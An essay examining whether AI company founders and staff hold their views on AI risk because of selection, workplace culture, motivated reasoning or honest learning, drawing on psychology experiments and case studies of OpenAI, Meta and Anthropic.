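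Hiring can shape people's beliefs as well as select for them. If a company asks applicants whether they believe in its mission, those who want the job have a reason to read its founders' essays and practise agreeing with them. Once hired, they work among people who use the same phrases and admire the founders for correctly predicting how fast AI would improve. Those predictions are some evidence of good judgement, but much weaker evidence that the company makes the world safer.

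A profession can also get used to danger. Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI researchers casually comparing their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, which are often 10 percent or higher. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI research with anaesthesia, where death rates stayed between 1 and 10 per 10,000 for more than two decades, over a hundred times the later rate. Doctors had studied the problem extensively, but the rate seemed good compared with the rest of medicine, so they treated each death as bad luck. The death rate fell after they adopted simple monitoring standards.

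Anaesthetists didn't want their patients to die, so their complacency is a good example of a harmful belief that needs no selfish motive. The comparison with bridges is less exact, because an engineer who doesn't build a bridge leaves people no worse off, while an AI developer who believes the duty argument thinks that refusing would leave the danger in place. This explains how someone could find a 10% chance of catastrophe intolerable and still develop AI, though it doesn't make the risk acceptable.

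Culture encourages different beliefs at different AI companies. At Anthropic, worrying about AI is respectable and may even help someone get hired. If culture shapes beliefs, employees who change companies should gradually adopt their new colleagues' views. Self-interest would lead to much the same result, because these employees would also be exchanging one company's shares for another's. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when they predict different behavior, as when OpenAI employees gave money to a candidate whom their company's president was paying to defeat.

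### Those who could convince themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the heads of the leading laboratories are the kind of people who could convince themselves that building superintelligence would be okay. They offer this as only part of the explanation, and partly as a guess. Their suggestion combines two claims that need different evidence.

The selection claim is that people who understood the danger didn't start AI companies. In 2015, some people worried that controlling a superintelligence would be as difficult as launching a rocket, and "None of them founded OpenAI." Yudkowsky and Soares add that they met puzzled looks when they said in public that AI would probably destroy the world and that this was unacceptable. But they suspect that a talented executive who called AI a world-ending issue could raise tens of millions of dollars from funders who perhaps believed it more sincerely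 than the executive did. Those funders would have helped select founders who could talk about extinction without letting the risk stop them.

The claim that founders of AI companies never understood the danger risks being circular. If founding a company is taken as proof that someone didn't understand it, no founder can count against the claim. Amodei looks like a counterexample, since he had worked on safety for years and still puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Testing the claim would require measuring people's understanding separately from their choices, perhaps by asking them to explain the case for extreme danger and having its supporters judge the answers.

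Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the founders deceived themselves and "found some way to convince themselves that everything would be fine". Their evidence is that almost all of the founders had seen the arguments, which they know because they spoke to many of them beforehand. But the founders could have honestly rejected those arguments. They could also have been mistaken without deceiving themselves, like the optimists in the example of the ten people.

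Self-deception would add little to that example. If wishful thinking raised everyone's estimate by 1, each person would have a 50% chance of acting, and the chance that at least one acts would rise from 97.5% to 99.9%. Those who act would expect about +1.6 instead of +1.3. From outside, the biased group would look almost the same as the honest one. A reckless project run by confident people is therefore poor evidence of self-deception, because selection alone would probably have produced it.

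Both claims could still be true. Skill at persuading oneself may be a stable trait, and founding a company may select for people who have it. Investors often want founders who are more confident than the facts justify, and if that confidence is misplaced, usually only the investors bear the loss.

### Beliefs before entry

To tell selection from conversion, we need to know what people believed before they joined. Suppose 70% of a company's staff accept the duty argument, compared with 40% of similar researchers elsewhere. If 60% of the staff already accepted it before they thought of applying, 20 points of the gap come from selection on entry, and at most 10 from a change of mind. If 40% had, selection on entry explains none of the gap.

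| Process | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on entry | Recruits already differ from similar people | Individuals' beliefs stay the same |
| Selection on exit | Recruits may be typical | Individuals' beliefs stay the same, but doubters leave |
| Shared culture | Recruits may be typical | Beliefs move towards those of colleagues, even where this brings no benefit |
| Motivated reasoning | Recruits may be typical | Beliefs move towards whatever benefits the person |

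Fischer and colleagues applied a version of this method to surveys of German students that began in the early 1980s, comparing the political views of first-semester students with those of students further on. In most fields, the differences were already there at the start. Economics was an exception, because although new economics students were already more sympathetic to classical liberalism than engineering students, their probability of agreeing with it rose by another 6.2 percentage points over nine semesters.

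That rise might have occurred because left-wing students dropped out of economics. To check, Fischer and colleagues repeated the analysis using only students who were satisfied with their grades, and then only those who had never changed subject. The result held both times. They think the students had learned something, since the change also appeared in departments without right-wing reputations. They acknowledge that students close to graduation might adopt opinions that suit future employers, though they doubt it. The surveys reached different students each time, so they can't show how any one person changed.

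A similar study of AI developers would have to start well before they apply for jobs. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic may come to accept its reasoning while preparing to apply, and researchers who first surveyed employees on their first day would mistake that change for selection. They would do better to survey doctoral students in machine learning every year and follow them into companies, universities and other careers, including those who later resign.

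Computer science students at Stanford already shared technology founders' dislike of regulation before most of them had run a company. This finding is the closest researchers have come to showing that AI developers held their views before they began the work. The evidence for the duty argument is limited to scattered cases, such as Altman's warning about AI before he co-founded OpenAI. Researchers could find more by reading what staff wrote on forums and in papers before AI companies recruited them, though people who publish their opinions about AI as students are probably not typical of those who later build it.

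## How self-interest changes beliefs, and what that shows

Nobody has followed AI researchers from university into their jobs to see whether the work changes what they believe. But psychologists and economists have studied people who were given a stake in one side of a question by chance, such as debaters assigned a side to argue. The two sides were alike at the start, so their later disagreement can't be explained by people choosing the side they already agreed with.

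### How a wish becomes a belief

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) gave what is probably the best-known account of the process. She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion also try to be rational, so they look for a justification that would persuade someone with nothing at stake, and they draw the conclusion only if they find one.

Suppose an AI company offers an engineer a very well-paid job, and she hopes it would be right to accept. She remembers the company's safety research more readily than the friend who left it in disgust. She may combine what she remembers into a new theory, for example that someone as careful as she is would make the company safer. She looks hard for mistakes in an essay arguing that such companies speed up a dangerous race, but is less critical of one that reassures her. She ends up with an argument she would be happy to give in public.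 Because she doesn't notice that she would have remembered other facts if she had wanted to stay in her old job, she has what Kunda calls an "illusion of objectivity".

Kunda tested part of this account by having people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference. They had presumably heard the same things about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. The difference among women also disappeared when the article described a less serious risk.

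However, wishes have only a limited effect on beliefs. In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda asked people to assess a study of caffeine and disease. People with a reason to dislike its conclusion rated its methods as less sound, but they still recognised which parts of the study were stronger. We should therefore expect motivated reasoning to matter most where the evidence leaves plenty of room for judgement. An AI developer would find it much easier to persuade herself that one more careful company makes the world safer than that a model passed a test it failed.

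People can also reach a convenient conclusion by choosing between respectable principles. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment on fair pay by Messick and Sentis. One person had worked seven hours for $25, and subjects had to say what another person should get for ten hours. The same hourly rate would give about $35.70, and equal pay would give $25. Subjects who were told that they had worked the ten hours themselves asked for $35.24 on average, close to the equal hourly rate. When someone else had worked the ten hours, subjects suggested $30.29, about halfway between the two amounts. Both answers are easy to defend without saying anything false. Freedom, openness and duty are respectable principles too, so a developer could pick whichever one suits her without making an obvious mistake.

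The psychologist Albert Bandura described a related process he called moral disengagement. He thought people normally feel guilty when they violate their own standards, but can avoid the guilt by redescribing what they do. They may say it serves a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse, give it a milder name, play down the harm, or place the responsibility on others. Developers make such a comparison when they say a careless company would do the work worse, and they place responsibility on others when they say AI will happen anyway. But a surgeon who amputates a leg can also say, correctly, that the operation serves a worthy purpose and that the alternative is worse. Bandura's list can help us notice possible excuses, but we still have to check whether the claims are true.

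### Debaters and bargainers

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four student debating competitions where the organisers decided at random which side each team must argue. The debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes, and answered questions just before they spoke. For a motion regretting freedom of movement in the European Union, for example, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen area. They could win money for accurate answers, so they had a reason to report what they really believed.

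Before the debaters knew their side, the two groups had the same beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, those arguing for a motion rated factual claims that supported it as 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also 6 points more confident that their side would win when other people debated the same motion in other rooms. These effects are modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a randomly chosen pair of opponents, the one arguing for the motion would hold the more favourable belief about 57% of the time. Even so, debaters' sides affected their factual beliefs more than their own politics did.

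The debate did little to bring the two sides together. After an hour of hearing each other argue, they were still 5 points apart on the facts and 8 points apart in confidence. The next day, when the competitions ended and the researchers lost contact with the debaters, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about the facts as other debaters, but just as biased in their confidence.

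Schwardmann and colleagues think the bias arose partly because debaters spent their preparation time thinking of arguments for their own side and then failed to allow for this, so they need not have wanted their side to be right. An AI company's policy staff may spend years thinking of arguments for the company's side. The researchers also found that debaters whose beliefs fit their side received higher scores. A founder who has to win over investors and recruits may similarly benefit from believing the pitch.

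Laboratory experiments have usually found larger effects. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes one of the best known, which Linda Babcock and three colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had half an hour to agree on a settlement while legal fees mounted. Each also guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a small bonus for coming close. Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses.

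Pairs who knew their roles from the start were less likely to settle. Babcock and her colleagues had expected this because they thought people would find it easier to read new information in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they had already made. If they are right, an engineer who studies the dangers of AI before thinking about a job should judge them more fairly than one who first reads about them after accepting an offer. Kunda reports a similar finding by Philip Tetlock. People who expected to justify their judgements to others were less biased, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence. Having to defend an AI company in public may therefore do little to reduce the bias of someone who has already founded it.

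Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*. They also found that pairs settled less often when they knew their roles first, and that people's biased weighing of the legal arguments accounted for this. But the effect on settlement was so much smaller than in the original that a statistical comparison of the two studies gave more support to there being no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still regard the replication as successful. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that the effect on people's beliefs was on average about half as large as in the original.

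In a 1997 study, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They gave the same lawsuit to 98 business students and asked half to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

| | Average gap between the two sides' predictions | Pairs that failed to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No list | $21,783 | 35% |
| Listed their own weaknesses | $4,676 | 4% |

There were only 49 pairs, so the true benefit could be much smaller. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not helped. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Adjudicators at the debating competitions also knew about self-persuasion, and slightly overestimated its size when researchers asked them to predict it, yet debaters still persuaded themselves. Anthropic was honest to admit in 2023 that its own work might bias it, but these findings suggest that admitting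 a bias does little to protect against it. A company would probably benefit more from writing out the best case against its own existence.

Professional training doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Stark and Milyavsky note that earlier research found overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness among both lawyers and law students when representing a client.

### Squatters and investors

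A debate or a bargaining exercise lasts a few hours, whereas an AI developer may have the same interest for decades. A study of squatters in Argentina is more informative about lasting interests. In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland on the outskirts of Buenos Aires, thinking it belonged to the state, but it was made up of 13 tracts with different private owners. When the provincial government expropriated the land for the squatters, eight owners accepted compensation and five went to court.

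*Property Rights and Beliefs* (Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2004) explains that the squatters couldn't have known in 1981 which owners would accept. Most of those who got legal titles received them between 1989 and 1991, and others followed in 1997 and 1998 after one owner dropped his lawsuit. Their neighbours on the remaining land still had no titles when the researchers surveyed the settlement in early 2003. The two groups had been very similar when they arrived, and the decisions of landowners they had never met determined who got titles, almost as a lottery would have.

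The survey asked whether people can succeed on their own or need the support of a large group, whether money is important for happiness, and similar questions. *The Formation of Beliefs* (2007), the published version of the study, reports that squatters with titles scored 20% higher on an index of beliefs that favour free markets. Their beliefs were broadly similar to those of the general population of Buenos Aires, although the squatters were much poorer. The difference was present at least four years after people received their titles, and for most of them more than ten years after. But they still owned the land, so we can't tell whether the beliefs would have outlasted the self-interest.

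The researchers also could not fully separate two explanations for why their beliefs changed. Families that own their homes may like to think that people get what they deserve, which would be motivated reasoning. But ownership may also have given them experiences that made individual effort seem more worthwhile.

The same difficulty arises with people who trade shares. Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. In an earlier version of the study (Margalit and Shayo, 2017), 62% of the subjects had never invested in the stock market. Investing moved the participants to the right on fairness, redistribution and whether success comes from merit or luck. They also became more supportive of privatising national insurance and letting people invest their own savings in shares.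 People with shares may want to think well of markets, but these investors had also spent six weeks learning how markets work, and many may have found them less alarming than they expected.

In another experiment, learning seems to have been an important reason people changed their views. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly gave Israeli voters financial assets, some Israeli and some Palestinian, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks before the 2015 election. The voters became more likely to choose parties that supported the peace process. Trading had made them more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions for peace. Jha and Shayo conclude that the voters weren't influenced by the prospect of directly earning money from a particular vote. They may have learned something true about their country that they had overlooked.

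Someone who joins an AI company and becomes less afraid of its models may also have learned something. So a change of belief after gaining a stake is only moderately good evidence of motivated reasoning, even when the stake was assigned at random.

### How much this says about AI developers

None of these experiments involved AI developers. Unlike the subjects, developers choose their work, and many know more about it than anyone who might correct them. They also have far more at stake than a debating prize. Most of the experiments lasted hours or weeks, and we don't know whether years of the same pressure would produce a much larger bias or whether the bias would stop growing early on.

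The effects in the debating study were too small to turn someone who thought AI would kill everyone into an enthusiast. But a small bias can change a close decision, like the one in the earlier example of a careful company entering the race. A founder who underestimated the effect of added rivalry by five percentage points could wrongly conclude that his company lowered the risk.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily produce a stronger bias. In a 1959 experiment that Schwardmann and colleagues include in their review, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. People paid $1 to do this later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who received nothing. Those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that people paid $20 had enough reason to tell a small lie, while those paid only $1 needed to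 believe that it wasn't really a lie.

The experiment was small, and its subjects had no careers to protect. But it suggests that well-paid staff may need an ideology less than other developers do, because they can admit that they work partly for the money, as Jasmine Sun heard some of them do. An independent developer who gives models away can't give that reason, so he may depend more on the belief that his work serves freedom. If so, critics who look for motivated reasoning only among highly paid developers may miss those who are more prone to it.

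### Why bias is hard to prove

Outside such experiments, it is very hard to show that anyone is reasoning badly. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed case of motivated reasoning had an innocent explanation. For example, smokers were less convinced than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may not have wanted to believe it, but they may also have already thought smoking was fairly safe, and it is reasonable for people to take their earlier beliefs into account.

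A numerical example shows how large this effect can be. Two researchers read a study that concludes a certain AI model is safe. Before reading it, one thought there was an 80% chance that the model was safe, and the other thought 20%. Both give the study a 50% chance of being sound, in which case its conclusion is correct, and a 50% chance of being worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss.

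1. The first researcher expects a sound study to find the model safe 80% of the time and a worthless one to do so 50% of the time. After reading the conclusion, she should think the study is 62% likely to be sound (0.8 ÷ 1.3).
2. The second researcher expects a sound study to find the model safe only 20% of the time. He should think the study is 29% likely to be sound (0.2 ÷ 0.7).
3. Both should become more confident that the model is safe. She should move from 80% to 92%, and he should move from 20% to 43%.

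He will criticise the study much more than she does. Both have reasoned correctly, because a surprising result is a good reason to suspect a mistake, but an observer could easily accuse either of them of bias. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this general point in 2019 about disagreements over climate change. People who distrust a source of evidence may be trying to get the right answer but disagree with others about which sources are credible.

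If the two researchers in the example then read an equally good study with the opposite conclusion, both should return to their original views. But in a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with opposite conclusions, and both groups came away with more extreme views, which the example can't explain. Kunda points out, however, that the subjects had also read criticisms of each study. Before they saw the criticisms, a single study had moved both groups towards its conclusion.

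Many later experimenters tried to solve the problem by randomly assigning people to see evidence that did or didn't suit their politics. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that this is usually not enough, because evidence that suits someone's politics also tends to fit what that person already believes. The experimenters have therefore varied both at once and can't tell which mattered.

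In "The Fake News Effect" (2024), Michael Thaler asked people to answer factual questions with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true figure was higher or lower than their guess, from a source that either always told the truth or always lied. Because they thought both were equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about whether the source was honest, so an unbiased person would trust the source equally in either case. But people tended to trust it more when the message favoured their party.

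To test AI developers this way, researchers could ask staff at AI companies, and similar people who work elsewhere, to guess how often a new model had failed a safety test, and then send each person a message of this kind. If staff trusted good news about their company's model more than bad news, while the others trusted both equally, that difference would be hard to explain without motivated reasoning. Such a test would cost little, but nobody appears to have run one.

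### Whether a biased belief is false

Even if the test showed that developers believe what suits them, their beliefs could still be true. Dismissing a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. If a man believes his house is worth a fortune because he wants to be rich, we still have to appraise the house to know whether he is right.

Motivated people sometimes reason better than others. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope in which a witness says that the taxi in a hit-and-run accident was green. Most people judge how likely this is from the witness's reliability and ignore the share of taxis that are green. But people asked to answer as the green taxi company's lawyer took that share into account. If 15% of taxis are green and the witness is right 80% of the time, the chance that the taxi was green is only 41%. The "lawyers" had a selfish reason to look for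 this argument, but they were right to use it. Similarly, companies that sell closed models have an interest in pointing out that nobody can recall open weights, but the point is still true.

Philosophers disagree more about what people should do when they learn that something irrelevant has influenced their beliefs. G. A. Cohen noticed that philosophers who had studied at Oxford, as he had, tended to accept a distinction that those who had studied at Harvard rejected. He thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Roger White argued in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) that such a discovery should worry us only if it gives us ordinary evidence that we are wrong, for example by revealing that equally capable people disagree.

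In "Irrelevant Influences" (2018), Katia Vavova proposed that people should become less confident in a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of that belief, to think they are mistaken. By this test, a developer who learns that her job may have biased her towards the duty argument can't answer that the argument is sound and that she was lucky to end up in a job that led her to it. She would be using her own judgement of the argument to show that her judgement was reliable.

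The experiments give her an independent reason to doubt herself, since they suggest that people in her position tend to err in their own favour. That reason is not overwhelming, because the effects are modest outside the laboratory and she may have learned something from her work. She should probably lower her confidence a little and look for evidence that people without her stake in the answer could check. If outsiders repeat a test of her company's model and get the same result, her hopes for the result no longer matter much.

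### How much an interested person's word is worth

Outsiders often can't check the evidence or follow the technical arguments, so they have to decide how much to trust a developer's claims. As with Nvidia's praise for open weights, this depends on how often the developer would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is safe enough to release, and then hears its developer say it is.

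Suppose the developer would say the model is safe enough 90% of the time when that was true and 30% of the time when it was false. The statement is then three times as likely if the model is safe enough, so a listener who started at 50% should raise their belief to 75% (0.9 ÷ 1.2). If the developer would say it 80% of the time when it was false, the listener's belief should rise only to 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7). The same method applies if the developer unexpectedly says that the model is not safe enough.

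| Says "safe enough" when it is true | Says "safe enough" when it is false | Belief that it is safe after hearing "safe enough" | Belief that it is safe after hearing "not safe enough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | The developer never says this |

Reassurance from the more biased developer should barely raise the listener's belief, but a warning from the same person should lower it by 17 points. This is why statements against a speaker's interest deserve more attention, provided the speaker really loses something by making them.

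The calculation is the same whether the developer is lying or sincerely mistaken, so someone who only wants to decide how far to trust a company doesn't need to know whether its founder is deceiving himself. The difference matters more to people who want to make companies' statements more reliable, because penalties for false statements may deter a liar but do much less to correct a founder who believes what he says.

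Many such statements can be stronger evidence than one. If ten of the more biased developers formed their opinions independently and all said the model was safe, the listener's belief should rise to about 76%, slightly higher than after one statement from the more reliable developer. But people at the same company read the same documents and own the same shares. If they would all make the same mistake, ten statements are no stronger evidence than one. An open letter signed by hundreds of people with the same interest may therefore be little stronger evidence than a letter signed by one of them.

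Nobody has measured the real percentages, and they surely depend on the question. A developer who falsely says that a model passed a published test would soon be in trouble, so the second percentage should be low for that claim. No such check exists for the claim that AI will be safer if her company builds it first, so it would be a mistake to treat the two claims alike because the same person made them.

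### Critics have interests too

Critics of AI companies also have careers that depend on their conclusions, even if they don't work for organisations that raise money to prevent a catastrophe. An author who has published a book about the end of the world would be embarrassed to change his mind. The debaters in the experiment shifted their beliefs after 15 minutes, though no money depended on which side was right, so earning less than the founders they criticise is unlikely to make people who argue for a living immune.

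Academics have more job security, but they aren't neutral either. A professor who has spent ten years warning about AI, or arguing that such warnings are exaggerated, would lose standing by admitting to having been wrong. Some academics depend on AI companies for research money or computing power, and many hope to work for them. A tenured professor in another field who has never written about AI has less to lose, but also knows less about it.

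We should therefore apply the same calculation to all of them. If a critic would call a model dangerous 90% of the time if it was dangerous and 80% of the time if it wasn't, the critic's warning should raise a listener's belief in the danger from 50% to only 53%. If an equally biased developer then says the model is safe, the listener should return to 50%, which gives little reason to release the model.

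The percentages can differ from person to person. A founder with billions of dollars in shares may well be less reliable than a researcher at a charity, and a critic with a long record of accurate predictions deserves more trust than one without. But people can also be biased when they estimate someone else's bias. Suppose a listener hears a developer call a model safe and a critic call it dangerous. If he assumes that the developer is as reliable as the more biased speaker in the table and the critic as reliable as the other, he should conclude that there is a 27% chance the model is safe. If he assumes the reverse, the same two statements should lead him to conclude that the chance is 73%. Like the students in the lawsuit, he may find it much easier to see bias in the side he already opposes.

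## Whether developers' positions changed when their interests did

A company's interests sometimes change at a known time, such as when it takes on investors, falls behind a rival or prepares to sell shares. Comparing what its leaders said before and after can help show why their beliefs suit their work.

If leaders believe what they want to believe, their opinions should shift to suit their new interests, and they should sincerely hold those opinions in private as well as in public. If they speak strategically, what they say in private should differ from what they say in public. If they are updating honestly, their opinions should follow new evidence even when this goes against their interests.

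Private papers are much better at exposing lies than self-deception. A liar may write the truth in his diary, but someone who has talked himself into a convenient belief will write the same thing there as in a press release, and so will someone who holds the belief for good reasons. To tell those last two apart, we need cases in which the evidence supports one position and the person's interests favor another, and such cases are rare.

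### OpenAI and openness

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in December 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world and encourage its researchers to publish. *The Openness of AI* (Harrison, Mulyar and colleagues, 2023) traces what happened next. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided a non-profit could not raise enough money for computing power. In April 2018 OpenAI announced that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept even the model's size secret, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever said OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong in its earlier openness.

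OpenAI's leaders decided they needed more money about a year before they said that safety concerns would limit what they published, which looks bad for OpenAI. Harrison and colleagues think companies often cite safety when they close their models but are trying to stay ahead of competitors. Two of the authors founded Nomic, which releases open models, so they have an interest too.

But Sutskever's opinion did not change with his financial interests. In January 2016, in the same email in which he called sharing useful for recruitment, he told his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He worried that an unscrupulous group could use published work to build an unsafe system. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI had no shareholders then, so Sutskever can't have invented this worry to excuse Microsoft's investment.

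The email is better evidence of strategic speech. OpenAI was promising openness to recruits while at least two of its founders privately expected to limit it. The promise probably mattered to recruits, because co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that enormous offers from richer companies had put him off and drawn him towards OpenAI's mission. When Sutskever said in 2023 that "we were wrong", he did not mention that he had expected from the start to change course.

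It is usually hard to tell why a company has withheld a model, because the most dangerous models also tend to be the most valuable. GPT-2 is a partial exception, since OpenAI had no product to protect when it held back the full version in February 2019. It released that version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics suspected a publicity stunt, and they may have been right, but OpenAI's conduct is slight evidence that its worry was sincere.

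OpenAI's return to open weights fits its commercial interests more closely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Less than two weeks later, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and in August it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. An honest person might also have changed position then, because releasing a model adds less danger when similar ones are already free. OpenAI had also trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and judged that this version still fell below its threshold for high risk. However, Altman's 2022 email about discouraging competitors is evidence that he saw a commercial use for open weights well before DeepSeek released R1.

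Several convenient positions are stronger evidence of self-interest than one. Suppose a company guided by self-interest would take the convenient position 90% of the time, while a company guided by evidence would do so half the time by chance. Someone who initially considered these explanations equally likely should be 64% confident in self-interest after one convenient position and 85% confident after three. OpenAI has arguably taken three, since it was open when it needed recruits, closed when it had investors, and partly open again when free rivals appeared. The 85% is probably too high, because people mostly examine companies that have reversed themselves, and one decision affects the next.

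### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a non-profit made some of the founders' private reasoning public. Fortune (2026) reported on the personal notes of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, which the judge quoted when she sent the case to trial. In September 2017, during negotiations with Musk over the company's future, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Brockman had told Musk days earlier that OpenAI would remain a non-profit.

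That November, Brockman and Altman again assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they were setting up a b-corp (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". In May 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

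These notes fit strategic speech much better than motivated reasoning, because Brockman knew that he wanted a billion dollars and saw that the assurance might be false. But OpenAI's public reason for the change, that it needed investors, was also true. It spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017 and $120 million over 2019 and 2020, and it would have struggled to raise such sums from donors.

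OpenAI argues in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk's lawyers quoted the notes selectively. Their filing quotes Brockman's conclusion that he and Sutskever wanted a b-corp, but the fuller notes from that day record the founders discussing several options, including an offer by Altman to let Musk pursue AI inside Tesla. The fuller notes look more like people thinking aloud than a settled plan to deceive, although this doesn't account for Brockman's own use of the word "lie".

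Both sides chose exhibits to win the case, and Musk had his own interests. OpenAI says he had its researchers help with Tesla's self-driving program in early 2017 and then hired one of them. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Trial Against OpenAI Hits Some Rough Spots in First Week* (2026) reported that Musk's three days of testimony cast doubt on his simple story of betrayal. Two days before the trial, Musk texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The Next Web reported that the jury never saw this message because the judge ruled it inadmissible.

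Musk's position on AI also changed in a way that suited his interests. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he incorporated xAI that same month. A new company would have gained the most from such a pause, though he could have sincerely wanted one and also wanted to be ready if nobody agreed to it.

### Meta's changes of course

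In his July 2024 letter praising open source, Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta could give its models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them. Over the next year, Meta's Llama 4 model disappointed many developers, and the company spent over $14 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, whose founder came to run Meta's AI research. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026 but released those of Muse Glimmer in August, the same month Zuckerberg published his essay on the danger of concentrated power.

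Zuckerberg could fairly reply that he never promised to release everything. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if a qualitative change in what its models could do made releasing them irresponsible. So he may have kept Muse Spark closed and released Muse Glimmer because Spark was more dangerous.

That policy would also allow Meta to sell its best model and use a weaker one to undercut its rivals. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what Meta's staff said about the danger when they decided to withhold Muse Spark. No lawsuit has produced their emails, so Meta looks less calculating than OpenAI partly because we know less about it. The case is fairly good evidence that Zuckerberg's position depends on Meta's interests, but very weak evidence about whether he is sincere.

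### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Investors had valued the company at about $4 billion that spring. By February 2026 they valued it at $380 billion, so a pause would have cost them far more. On 24 February Anthropic replaced the promise with a policy of publishing safety plans and risk reports. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

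Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Time that stopping while its rivals carried on would not help anyone. This is a serious version of the duty argument. Anthropic had also hoped that other companies and governments would adopt similar rules, but by 2026 it had learned that most would not bind themselves so strictly. It had already loosened the promise in October 2024, when it said it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without them.

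However, Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. It promised to pause in order to bind itself when a pause would hurt its interests, and the danger of falling behind was the most obvious reason it might later want to break the promise. Its leaders may well have learned something about their competitors, but they abandoned the commitment just as keeping it began to hurt the company.

In the same week, Anthropic's leaders risked a large loss of sales by refusing the Pentagon's demand to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from the company's contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only AI laboratory to refuse, and that the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products. The refusal was good publicity and Anthropic prospered afterwards, but its leaders couldn't have known that in February, when the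 label threatened their sales to every business that worked with the military.

So the theory that Anthropic's leaders believe whatever makes money is too simple. They may find it hardest to accept conclusions that would stop them from building AI. Refusing the Pentagon limited who could use Claude and for what, whereas the old pledge could have stopped Anthropic from training Claude's successors. This is only a guess based on two decisions, but it would also explain why companies have agreed to restrictions while continuing to build frontier AI.

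### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 before it sold shares to the public, is a useful comparison with its essays because a company can be liable for false statements to investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the prospectus played down the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will invite outside evaluators in even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it might lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to develop better AI, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

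These statements are compatible, because slowing down alone could ruin Anthropic, while a law that slowed everyone would leave its competitive position roughly unchanged. Anthropic also disclosed the danger to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the filing's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The statements differ mostly in emphasis, and much less than Brockman's assurances differed from his notes.

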